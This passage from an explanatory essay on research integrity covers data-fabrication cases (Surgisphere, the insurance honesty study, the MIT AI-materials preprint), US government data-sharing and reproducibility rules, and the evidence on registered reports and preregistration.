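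The *Lancet* paper was retracted after two weeks. The other Surgisphere study was retracted at the same time, and in July the *Lancet* also retracted and replaced the favourable comment, according to Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020).

*COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that the WHO's safety board reviewed the available figures on deaths and found no reason to change the WHO's trial, so the WHO announced on 4 June that the hydroxychloroquine arm would continue. A day later, RECOVERY, a large British trial, stopped enrolling patients for the drug because it had not reduced deaths. The *Lancet* paper was therefore right that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital, but it deserved no credit because nobody could tell whether its evidence was real.

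The WHO's short pause seems defensible, since continuing would have led to deaths if the warning had been accurate. The journals have less of an excuse, because they could have asked for the same audit before publication, when a refusal would have harmed only the authors.

### The honesty pledge on an insurance form

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. In their main field experiment, an American car insurer asked customers to write down their odometer readings and sign a promise that the information was true. The researchers subtracted an earlier reading on file to calculate how far each car had been driven. Drivers had a reason to understate this, since lower mileage can mean a lower premium. Those who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles (10%) than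 those who signed at the bottom.

Government agencies in several countries tested the idea. BuzzFeed News reports that the US tax authority credited it with bringing in an extra $1.6 million from government vendors in one quarter.

The researchers did not post the data until 2020, when they and two colleagues published six laboratory studies that had failed to find the effect. By then they had noticed that the two groups' earlier odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles, although those readings dated from before anyone had signed anything. They suspected a fault in how the insurer had assigned customers to the two forms, and did not retract the paper. A group of researchers who wished to remain anonymous then downloaded the file and found much worse problems. In August 2021 they set these out with Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif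 Nelson. There were four main signs of fabrication:

1. Most people drive a moderate distance, and only a few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, about as many customers had driven 1,000 miles as 10,000 or 40,000. If a computer had picked distances at random between 0 and 50,000 miles, about 1,349 of the 13,488 customers would fall into each 5,000-mile band. The top two bands contained 1,313 and 1,339, and nobody had driven more than 50,000 miles.
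2. People often round large numbers when they write them down. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, but the readings from the experiment ended that way no more often than chance would produce.
3. The earlier readings for customers' first cars were in two fonts, with 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Customers in Calibri had "twins" in Cambria whose readings were higher by less than 1,000 miles. This was easiest to see among the 22 Calibri customers with four cars, since each had a twin who matched on all four. In a million simulations, chance never produced two groups so alike.
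4. The earlier readings in Calibri were often round numbers and those in Cambria were not. This is what would happen if someone had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading.

Someone seems to have doubled the sample by copying it, then made up the experiment's mileage readings by adding a random number of up to 50,000 to each earlier reading. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) suggests that this person could have created the effect of signing at the top by adding 2,500 miles to half the records in one group and subtracting 2,500 from half the records in the other. This gives an average difference of about 2,500 miles between the groups, close to the published result.

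All five authors agreed that the data were fake, and the journal retracted the paper. The statistics could not show who was responsible. Ariely, the only author in contact with the insurer, denied fabricating anything and said the data had come from the company.

The insurer, the Hartford, said in 2021 that it could not find any data from the project, but it found the file two years later. Fountain (2023), in *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*, reports that the company had sent Ariely data on about 3,700 policies, whereas the paper covered more than 13,000. The Hartford said someone had manipulated its data and added fabricated records, which it believed happened after it sent the file. Nobody has publicly established who did it.

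*Fabrication in a study about honesty* had treated the earlier readings in Calibri as real, but the company's count suggests that some were not. If the Hartford supplied only 3,700 policies, about 3,000 of those 6,744 rows did not come from its file either.

### Matching numbers from a bad file

A computational reproduction would not have caught any of this. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* divides a forensic check into three questions: whether the raw data are right, whether the researchers calculated their variables correctly from them, and whether the statistical analysis was suitable. In the insurance study, the variables were calculated correctly, the test was reasonable, and the data gave the published difference of 2,428 miles. Adjusting for the earlier readings, a simple robustness check, raised the difference to 2,487 miles, which would have made the result look slightly better.

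If a study's data are invented, rerunning its code on them still reproduces the published results. A match is about equally likely whether the data are real or invented, so it is almost no evidence that they are real (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

In 2002 Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people did much better on three proofreading tasks with evenly spaced deadlines than with a single deadline at the end. The economist Kyle Hyndman obtained the data from Ariely in 2006 and passed them to Data Colada in 2023. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), the bloggers reproduced all nine averages and their standard errors in the paper's main figure. Some of the published test statistics did not match, apparently because Ariely and Wertenbroch had changed the averages in a later draft without updating the tests.

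The individual rows were much stranger. In the group with a single deadline, 18 of the 20 participants matched another participant in the number of errors found on each of the three tasks, and the matching participants' ID numbers were always ten apart. People who did well on one task were barely more likely to do well on the next, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.27. In a replication by Hyndman and Alberto Bisin, the same correlations were 0.74 to 0.90. The bloggers concluded that someone had tampered with the data or fabricated them.

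The journal retracted the paper in September 2026. Its editor, Simine Vazire, told Retraction Watch that the failed replication alone had not been grounds for even an investigation. Ariely accepted that the data could not be trusted and said he was not sure how this had happened. Wertenbroch, who said he had never had access to the data, asked for the retraction.

Hyndman had held the file for 17 years before he sent it to specialists in detecting fraud. Sharing data doesn't help much unless someone with the right skills examines them. Even a skilled search may find nothing, because a more careful fabricator could have drawn the insurance mileages from a realistic distribution and rounded some of them. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of invented datasets and almost never accuse a real one. A clean inspection then lowers the odds of fabrication by only about 30%, whereas finding clear signs of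 fabrication makes it nearly certain.

Comparing the data with an earlier record is a more direct test. Harvard did this when it investigated Gino, who co-wrote the insurance study, over several other experiments. According to Data Colada, Harvard's report on one of these experiments lists 104 rows in which the posted ratings differed from the originals. Harvard found that Gino had committed misconduct. She disputes this and has sued the university.

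The lawsuit has since also raised doubts about a file presented as original. Poets&Quants (2025) reports that Harvard accuses Gino of submitting a dataset last saved in September 2023 but backdated to July 2010. Gino denies the charges. Either way, anyone checking a study should, where possible, get the original records from whoever collected them rather than from the researcher whose work is being checked.

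### The MIT preprint

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper online about an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams that used the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

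The paper earned a lot of credit without passing peer review. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that two of MIT's leading economists praised it and that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it. Toner-Rodgers also submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. According to the technology site ITC.ua, doubts began when an outside programmer with a degree in materials science asked MIT professors how the tool worked and how it had led to more innovation.

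MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025 and disavowed the paper on 16 May. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT stated that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. The author had not followed its instruction to request the paper's withdrawal, so MIT asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. It also contacted the journal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists named in the paper's acknowledgments, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

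MIT said student privacy laws and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the review's outcome. It did not say whether Toner-Rodgers had invented the data, whether any company had supplied data, or whether the experiment had taken place. It described its request as a way to "mitigate the effects of misconduct", but did not specify the misconduct. It also said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT, without saying why.

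Outsiders therefore have to take MIT's word that the paper is unreliable. That is better evidence than the author's word, which they relied on before, because MIT had seen the results of an investigation and had little to gain from disowning a famous paper by its own student. But other researchers can't learn from the case how to spot similar papers.

A journal's data policy might not have stopped this paper either. The AEA's policy makes an exception for confidential data, and an author who invented a company's data could qualify for it by giving the same explanation as an author who had signed a real confidentiality agreement.

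### When the data really are confidential

Data Colada proposed that all journals require authors to post their data, except in the rare cases where this is impossible. Such cases are not rare in medicine and economics, where many studies use hospital, tax or company records.

But confidentiality may require researchers to withhold less than they suggest. The insurance file had masked policy numbers, so the researchers could post it without identifying any drivers. Ariely cited confidentiality agreements when he declined to name the insurer to BuzzFeed News, though outsiders needed the name to ask for the original file. Surgisphere withheld its client contracts and audit report as well as the patients' records. A reviewer bound to secrecy could probably have read the contracts without seeing any patient's details.

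A journal could ask the owner of the data directly what it supplied, when, and how many records the data contained. The Hartford's count of 3,700 policies would have exposed the problem in 2012. A reviewer could have contacted ten hospitals chosen at random from the 671 supposedly in the Surgisphere dataset. If half had never supplied data, the chance of all ten confirming that they had would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Such checks would make a wholly invented dataset much harder to publish, though they would not prove that the data were accurate.

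The journal should also ask the owner to let someone independent examine the records on site, checking the raw data for odd patterns and rerunning the code.

If the owner refuses both requests, an editor might still publish the study, clearly labeled as based on unverified data, because another hospital network or company may be able to test the claim. Doctors and governments should not base lasting decisions on the study. But an unverified warning about a drug may justify pausing a trial for a few days while the safety board reviews deaths among the trial's own patients.

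## Government rules on data sharing and reproducibility

A journal that wants to see an author's data can only refuse to publish the paper. A government has more power because it funds much of the research and decides which studies to base its regulations on. It can require the researchers it funds to share their data, or it can tell its officials to discount studies whose data are closed or whose results nobody has reproduced. The United States has tried both. A sharing rule penalises researchers for withholding data but still lets officials use the finding. Telling officials to discount a study withholds credit from the finding itself, so it can lead them to reject a correct finding.

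### What federally funded researchers must share

Since 25 January 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required a data-sharing plan from everyone who applies for money to produce scientific data. Its previous policy, from 2003, covered only large awards. NIH (2020) announced the new policy two years ahead. Applicants describe in about two pages which data they will produce, which they will share and where. NIH staff assess the plan, which does not affect the score that outside reviewers give the application.

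The policy covers recorded facts of good enough quality for others to validate and replicate the findings. This includes unpublished data, such as data from experiments that found nothing. The policy excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and physical specimens, and its definition of data does not mention analysis code, which leading economics journals require. Researchers must release the data they share when they publish a paper based on them or when the funding period ends, whichever comes first.

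NIH chose not to require researchers to share all their data, although many people who commented on a draft wanted sharing to be the default. It expects researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing" and to explain any legal, ethical or technical limits in the plan. The approved plan then becomes a condition of the grant. If researchers break it, NIH can add conditions, end the award or take the breach into account in later funding decisions. But researchers can comply while sharing little data if their plan said they would and gave an acceptable reason.

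In August 2022, the White House memorandum *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022) recommended that federal agencies make articles from research they fund, and the data behind them, free to access on publication. This ended an optional 12-month delay for articles. Agencies had until the end of 2025 to comply. They could make exceptions for privacy, security, intellectual property and other legal or practical limits, and Nelson suggested giving partial access in those cases, such as through a secure data centre or by removing sensitive variables. The memorandum set no penalties for researchers and left enforcement to each agency.

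There appears to be no published measure of how often researchers have complied with either policy. Nelson credited an earlier memorandum, from 2013, with making over 8 million publications available, but counting free articles is much easier than checking whether a dataset is complete. Most ecology authors did not share all their data and code even when the journal asked for code, so an approved plan is weak evidence that anyone could rerun the study.

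### The EPA's discount for closed data

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollution, and to do so it relies on "dose-response" studies, which estimate how much harm a given exposure causes. In April 2018 it proposed to stop basing regulations on such studies unless their data were public. That proposal and a revised version in 2020 drew nearly a million comments. The EPA then adopted a milder rule on 6 January 2021, two weeks before President Trump's first term ended. Under EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), officials would have worked as follows:

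1. They would review all the relevant studies to decide whether a substance was harmful, even if the data were closed.
2. They would pick out the dose-response studies that drove the proposed limit, which the EPA called "pivotal science".
3. For each of these, they would check whether outside experts could reanalyse the data, either publicly or through restricted access to confidential records.
4. If so, they would give the study "greater consideration". If not, they would give it "lesser consideration", unless the EPA's head, the Administrator, granted an exemption.

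The EPA wanted outsiders to be able to do computational reproductions and robustness checks. Its 2018 draft rule used the word "replicate", but after commenters complained that this was unclear, the agency explained that it had meant "reanalyze". The rule did not require anyone to do the reanalysis, so a study with open data would have received greater consideration even if no one had ever looked at the data.

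The EPA listed nine factors for deciding how much less a closed study should count, but no weights. Suppose two equally good studies estimate how much a certain rise in pollution increases deaths. One uses confidential records and finds an increase of 8%, and the other uses open data and finds 2%. With equal weights, the average is 5%. If officials give the closed study a quarter of the open study's weight, the average falls to 3.2%, and the estimated benefit of cleaner air falls by more than a third, though nobody has found a fault in the closed study. The discount would raise the estimate if the open study had found the larger effect. Some commenters nevertheless expected the rule to favour the companies the EPA regulates, but the agency denied that it would.

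The EPA argued for the rule on the grounds that outsiders could find errors and test other assumptions if they had the data, and that journals could not be relied on to provide the data. It cited a study of 1,072 articles from journals with data-sharing policies. The share of articles with available data averaged 35% and ranged from 0% to 83% across journals.

The presidents of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that the 2018 version of the EPA's rule threatened "the credibility of regulatory science". The EPA's Science Advisory Board supported greater data sharing but objected to the 2020 version, arguing that the scientific method requires using all credible data. This objection is weaker against the final rule, which gave less weight to studies with closed data instead of excluding them.

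### How a court ended the rule

The EPA had issued the rule under a "housekeeping" power, which lets the heads of departments manage their internal affairs. Environmental groups sued. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brian Morris found on 27 January 2021 that the rule went beyond housekeeping because it limited the agency's discretion to consider certain research in future regulations. He therefore ruled that the EPA had been wrong to put it into effect immediately, and postponed it to 5 February.

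The Biden administration, which had taken office a week before this ruling, conceded that a housekeeping power could not support such a rule and asked the court to cancel it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) did so on 1 February, before the rule's postponed effective date.

The rule ended because the EPA had used the wrong legal power, so Morris did not have to decide whether it is reasonable to discount closed studies. A 2002 appeals court decision, which Morris cited in *Environmental Defense Fund et al v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, 2021), came closer to that question. The appeals court said it would be "impractical and unnecessary" to make agencies obtain and publish the data behind every study they rely on.

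### The 2025 order and its two meanings of "reproducible"

In his second term Trump returned to the subject with *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order signed on 23 May 2025 that covers federal agencies generally. It lists nine properties that science should have, and the first is that it is "reproducible". Others include transparency, openness about error and acceptance of negative results.

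The order does not define "reproducible", but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did a month later, in guidance to agencies. OSTP (2025) calls a finding reproducible if independent researchers can test the hypothesis by several methods and consistently get results that confirm or refute it. It uses "replicability" for getting the same result from the same experiment under the same conditions. Both definitions describe kinds of replication, not rerunning the original code on the original data, which is how the EPA had understood reproducibility in 2021. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* adds to the confusion by listing "replicable" as the first of the nine properties, where the order has "reproducible".

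The order allows officials to use an unreplicated study. They must weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, considering factors such as replicability, study design, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings if they have them and where practicable, subject to privacy and confidentiality.

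Each agency head appoints a senior official to run the process for judging alleged violations of the order. This official must be a political appointee or another senior manager from outside the career civil service. The official may, but need not, consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process. He or she can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for possible discipline. Unless another law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to pursue a complaint under the order.

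Agencies published their first plans for applying the order in August 2025, with further reports due each September from 2026. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) mostly presents the order as a continuation of existing work, and NIH's director described gold standard science as "embedded in everything we do". Such plans describe what agencies intend but are a poor guide to how officials have weighed particular studies, and there was still little evidence on that in late 2026.

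### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters see the order as a response to the failures that the large replication projects found. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* says the order puts the weight of the federal government behind using research that provides true knowledge. The aim is reasonable because people who must obey a regulation have a strong claim to know that the evidence for it is sound.

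However, the order's own examples of bad practice have little to do with replication. In one, the National Marine Fisheries Service restricted lobster fishing based on a worst-case projection of the whale population that the agency itself thought was "very likely" wrong. An appeals court overturned the agency's opinion. In another, agencies used a climate scenario that assumed implausibly high coal use. Openness about assumptions, which the order requires, would have helped in both cases, but repeating a study would not have.

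Some of the best-known advocates of replication accepted the order's aims but worried about how agencies would apply them. Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), a group that included Brian Nosek and the editor of *Nature*, pointed out in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might each fail some of the nine tests. The conclusion is still secure because many different kinds of study agree. They advised agencies to apply the tests mainly to a body of evidence and less to single studies. They also wanted critics of a finding to meet the same standards as its authors.

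Who judges a study may matter more than how the order is worded. The nine properties are broad enough that a determined official could find fault with almost any study, and a political appointee may have a reason to. Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports that a unit inside the Administrator's office replaced the EPA's independent research office in 2025. This change leaves fewer scientists independent of the people who would apply the order, though it does not show that anyone has misused it.

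### A study that nobody can open or repeat

These rules are hardest to apply to long-term health studies. Suppose that in 1985 researchers enrolled 20,000 adults in ten towns, promised them confidentiality, and followed them for 25 years. They measured air pollution near each person's home and collected medical records and death certificates. After allowing for age, smoking and income, they found that death rates were 15% higher in the most polluted towns than in the cleanest. The researchers can't publish the records because they would identify participants. No one can repeat the study under the same conditions either, because the air in all ten towns is now much cleaner and it would be unethical to pollute it again.

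NIH's policy would cause few difficulties for a similar study that began today. The researchers could ask participants at the start to agree to limited sharing, then put the records in a repository open only to approved users. For the 1985 study, the original promise might rule this out, and NIH would accept that as a reason not to share the records.

The EPA's 2018 proposal would have excluded the study unless the Administrator exempted it. Under the 2021 rule, the study would have received greater consideration if outside experts could examine the records in confidence. Otherwise it would have qualified for an exemption on two grounds, since its data predated the rule and were protected by privacy law. But exemptions were at the Administrator's discretion, so a new Administrator could have discounted the study after a predecessor had given it full weight, even if the evidence had not changed.

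The 2025 order is just as flexible. The study doesn't meet OSTP's definition of replicability, because nobody can recreate the conditions, but it could meet the definition of reproducibility if studies in other places, using other methods, also found that pollution shortens lives. Officials could therefore cite either definition, depending on whether they wanted to use the study or discount it.

Supporters of these rules are right that someone should check such a study before the government imposes costly limits, since a coding error could have produced the 15%. But outsiders can look for errors without making the records public. An independent team did this with the Harvard Six Cities study, which in 1993 linked air pollution to earlier deaths. The team reanalysed the study's confidential data and in 2000 reported nearly the same result.

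If privacy law stops everyone from publishing medical records, the records will be unavailable for sound and unsound studies alike, so their absence is only weak evidence against a study. Refusing to show them to a reviewer who is bound to secrecy and legally allowed to see them, as Surgisphere did, is more suspicious. An agency could therefore discount only those studies whose researchers refuse a confidential check that the law allows.

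Reanalysis cannot show whether the polluted towns differed in some way that the researchers never measured, such as having more dangerous jobs. To find out, officials need evidence that does not share this weakness. Ten more studies comparing polluted towns with clean ones might all have the same flaw. A study of how deaths changed in one town after its steelworks closed would probably add more, because it compares the town with itself. A critic who blames the extra deaths on dangerous jobs should also have to produce data, as Lupia and colleagues recommend.

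The EPA often can't wait for all this evidence. The Clean Air Act requires the agency's air quality criteria to reflect "the latest scientific knowledge", and leaving an old limit in place is also a decision. If officials discount a sound study, people may die from pollution that a stricter limit would have prevented. If they rely on a flawed one, companies and their customers may pay for controls that do little good. Neither harm depends on whether the study's records are public.

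## Registered reports: accepting a study before its results are known

Journals and agencies usually judge a study once its authors know what they found, and by then the authors have reasons to want a particular result. A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the authors collect any data. The journal then publishes it whatever the outcome, as long as the authors followed their stated plan. The format aims to reduce the number of unreliable results by giving credit for a good question and a sound method, rather than by withholding credit from results that others can't reproduce.

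Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, recounts in *A vaccine against bias* how a journal rejected his first paper in 1999. One reviewer called the methods solid but the findings "not very important". Chambers later helped to develop registered reports. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept them, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*.

### From plan to published paper

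The procedure has four steps:

1. The authors submit an introduction, their methods, their planned analyses and any pilot data. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask reviewers to judge the importance of the question, the logic of the hypotheses and the soundness of the method, including its statistical power.
2. The authors revise the plan in response to the reviews. The editor then rejects it or accepts the article in principle.
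3. The authors carry out the study. If they need to make a substantial change, for instance to the participants or the main analysis, they ask the editor first. They report smaller changes in the paper.
4. The authors add their results and discussion, and the reviewers read the whole paper. As *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* explains, the journal publishes it if the authors followed the plan, labelled any extra analyses as unplanned and interpreted their findings sensibly.

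Reviewers cannot reject the finished paper for having a dull result, but *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* warns that they can reject it if the authors departed from the plan without permission.

Early review also lets reviewers point out flaws while the study can still be changed. In the invented study of walking and memory, a reviewer might notice that the walkers could guess what the psychologist hoped to find. The psychologist could then give the sitters an equally plausible task. If the reviewer noticed the problem in a finished paper, they could only ask for a caveat or a new experiment.

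### What the psychologist gains from a positive result

Suppose the psychologist finds no difference in recall between walkers and sitters. An ordinary journal may reject the paper, so the psychologist may be tempted to try other measures of memory until one gives a significant result. If walking has no effect, trying five unrelated measures at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one significant result. A significant result from one planned test with 80% power has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the psychologist can pick the best of five measures, the ratio falls to at most 4.4, even if a real effect would always show up on at least one of them.

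In a registered report, researchers specify the measure in advance and get a publication whatever the result. The format also reduces publication bias. If 20 teams test a false claim at the 5% significance threshold, on average one will get a significant result by chance. Readers of a journal that prints only positive findings will see only that result, but if all 20 studies were registered reports, they would see the other 19 too. Those null results can be informative because reviewers have checked the studies' statistical power in advance.

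Acceptance in principle guarantees publication but not other scientists' interest in a null result, so authors still have some reason to hope for a positive one. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that papers with more supported hypotheses tended to receive more citations, among both registered reports and ordinary papers.

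### Preregistration without a journal

Researchers can also preregister a study on their own by uploading a time-stamped plan to a public archive before they look at the data. Binney and colleagues (2025) call this the lightest form of preregistration and registered reports the strongest. With the lightest form, nobody has to approve the plan, promise to publish the results or compare the paper with the plan.

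Many authors depart from such plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. All but two deviated from the plan, and only one disclosed every deviation. Deviating from a bad plan can improve a study, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the preregistered papers either kept to the plan or disclosed all their deviations.

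It is therefore unclear how much preregistration helps by itself. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The only study they found of preregistration alone gave no sign that it reduced selective analysis. Another study, of 15,992 test statistics, found that preregistration helped only when authors had specified their analysis in detail.

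Registered reports should follow their plans more closely because reviewers have the plan in front of them, but little direct evidence tests this. Clayson's team checked 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, according to The Transmitter. Researchers had published 92 of them, and only 15 of those (16%) followed the plan fully. That figure combines the two formats, so it can't show whether journal review made a difference. Readers often can't check for themselves, since only some journals put the accepted plan online, according to *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution*.

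A dishonest researcher can analyse the data first and upload a "plan" afterwards. A registered report makes this harder because the journal's reviewers may ask for a different sample or a new control group, and someone who has already collected the data can't comply.

### 44% against 96%

The best-known evidence for registered reports is how often their results fail to support their authors' predictions. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

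The 96% is too high to be a full record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true, only 80% of the results would be positive if every study had 80% power. The 44% is much more plausible, because it is the expected rate at that power if about 54% of the hypotheses were true.

Two later comparisons found smaller gaps:

| Comparison | Hypotheses counted | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
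|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | First in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, psychology and health | All, if at least partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | First in each paper | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | All | 54% | 79% |

O'Mahony's comparison was the most careful. It matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on a similar topic where possible. Most of the ordinary papers in Scheel's sample came from journals that had published none of the registered reports, and those journals may have had looser standards. However, the people who classified O'Mahony's results knew which format they were reading, and this could have influenced them in unclear cases.

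Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found only ten registered reports in sport science. Chance could easily explain the gap in positive rates between the two formats for first hypotheses. The gap for all hypotheses was statistically significant, but the 41 hypotheses from registered reports came from ten papers, so they were not all independent.

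### Whether authors save their doubtful ideas for registered reports

Registered reports might have fewer positive results because researchers use them to test different hypotheses. A researcher who expects a null result has more to gain from guaranteed publication than one who expects a positive one. O'Mahony discussed this explanation and could not rule it out.

Many registered reports are replications of findings that somebody already doubted, but this accounts for little of the gap, because leaving out the replications raises Scheel's figure only from 44% to 50%.

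The general version is harder to dismiss. It can't explain why 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, since the studies would need 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. But it could in principle explain O'Mahony's figures. On average, registered reports fully supported 35% of their hypotheses, and ordinary papers 62%. Studies with 80% power and honest reporting would produce these figures if 42% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 77% of those in ordinary papers were true.

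The large replication projects give some reason to doubt that ordinary hypotheses are so likely to be true. If 77% of them were true and researchers reported every test honestly, nearly all positive findings would be true. But only 49.3% of the papers tested in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* replicated. Riskier hypotheses probably explain part of the gap, and less selective reporting much of the rest.

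A randomised trial would be a better test, because authors could not choose the format to suit the hypothesis. Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, but no results seem to have appeared. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, describes trials of a related policy, in which a journal commits to a paper before the authors collect the extra data that reviewers request. The Center was still recruiting journals in July 2025. Meta Eindhoven's *Scientific reform* argues that no feasible study could show that such reforms make science better. This seems too pessimistic about narrower questions, such as whether a journal's offer of early acceptance changes the share of null results.

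### Quality, open data and replication

Researchers who read registered reports tend to rate them highly. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review pairs of psychology and neuroscience papers, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers by the same authors or from the same journals. The Publication Plan's *Are Registered Reports living up to expectations* (2021) reports that registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, most of all on the rigour of their methods and analysis. The criteria included novelty and creativity, which some people had feared the format would reduce.

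These ratings measure reviewers' opinions of a paper, and reviewers who recognised the format and approved of it may have rated the paper generously. More careful researchers may also be more likely to choose registered reports. Several members of Soderberg's team work at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format.

O'Mahony found that registered reports came with shared data, code and materials more often than ordinary papers did. Nobody seems to have tested whether the shared files are complete enough for others to rerun the analysis. The packages at *Management Science* showed that a link to shared files is a weak guarantee that the analysis can be rerun.

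O'Mahony also checked 12 registered reports and 12 ordinary papers for signs that the authors had invented a hypothesis after seeing the results and presented it as a prediction. These signs appeared only in the ordinary papers, but the sample was very small.

The most useful evidence for a norm about reproducibility would be a direct comparison of how often positive findings from registered reports and from standard papers replicate, but no such study appears to exist. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the research in psychology, called the evidence on registered reports limited and listed better reporting of null results, more transparency and higher study quality as potential benefits.

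### The retraction of a paper about rigour

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to show that rigorous methods make findings replicable. The methods were preregistration, large samples and open materials, not registered reports. Four laboratories had spent six years developing new findings in social and behavioural science, confirming them in large preregistered studies and then replicating each other's work. The paper covered 16 findings and reported a replication rate of 86%. On average, the effects in independent replications were 97% as large as in the confirmatory studies.

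The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented this as evidence that the field's reforms were "on the right track". The paper's authors included the Center's director, Brian Nosek, and Leif Nelson of Data Colada.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised two main objections. The first, set out in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), was that the study could not show what had caused the high replication rate. All four laboratories used the rigorous practices, so there was no comparison group. If they had picked large, easily detected effects, those effects would have replicated well anyway.

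The second objection was more damaging. The paper stated that the authors had preregistered all their analyses, but Bak-Coleman and Devezer could find no plan for the analysis behind its title. According to *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the project had set out to study a different question, whether investigating an effect scientifically makes it shrink. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec*, searched the project's public files and found a 2018 plan describing an analysis that ended up in the appendix and a 2019 plan describing exploratory work that was not in the paper.

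The missing plan mattered because, as in SCORE, the replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Protzko and colleagues counted every replication that was significant in the predicted direction, including laboratories' replications of their own findings. Under the measure the critics preferred, the rate was 71%, according to the student magazine Spiegeloog. That is still high, but without a plan readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had chosen their definition before or after seeing the results.

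The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which cites misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and incomplete reporting. Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, also found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilot studies, although the paper claimed that the pilots were preregistered. Before the journal accepted the paper, a reviewer had complained that it lacked detail on the pilots.

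*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes a statement in which the retracted paper's authors wrote, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They also posted plans for a new version. One of the critics, commenting on Hullman's post, rejected the idea that this was an embarrassing mistake, and said the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and drawn conclusions that did not match the study's design.

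The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration provides little assurance if nobody checks the plan. The paper linked to its supposed plan, but Hullman suspected that the authors' reputations had made reviewers less inclined to check it. In a registered report, reviewers compare the paper with the plan as a main part of the second review. The retraction does not show that the 16 findings are false or that large samples and preregistration are useless.

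### What a good plan leaves unchecked

Reviewers can approve a poor measure. If the word list in the walking study is so easy that almost everyone remembers 29 of the 30 words, the study will find no difference whether or not walking helps. Pilot data might expose this, but authors don't always have any. The journal would then publish a misleading null result, and that mistake may be harder to recognise than a false discovery.

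The format also does little to improve weak theory. O'Mahony expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly, but the share of clearly identifiable hypotheses was almost the same in both formats, at 69% and 68%. Anne Scheel reported in 2022 that many hypotheses in registered reports were so vague that it was impossible to tell how the authors had tested them. *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025) argues that preregistration makes bad science harder to do but does not turn it into good science.

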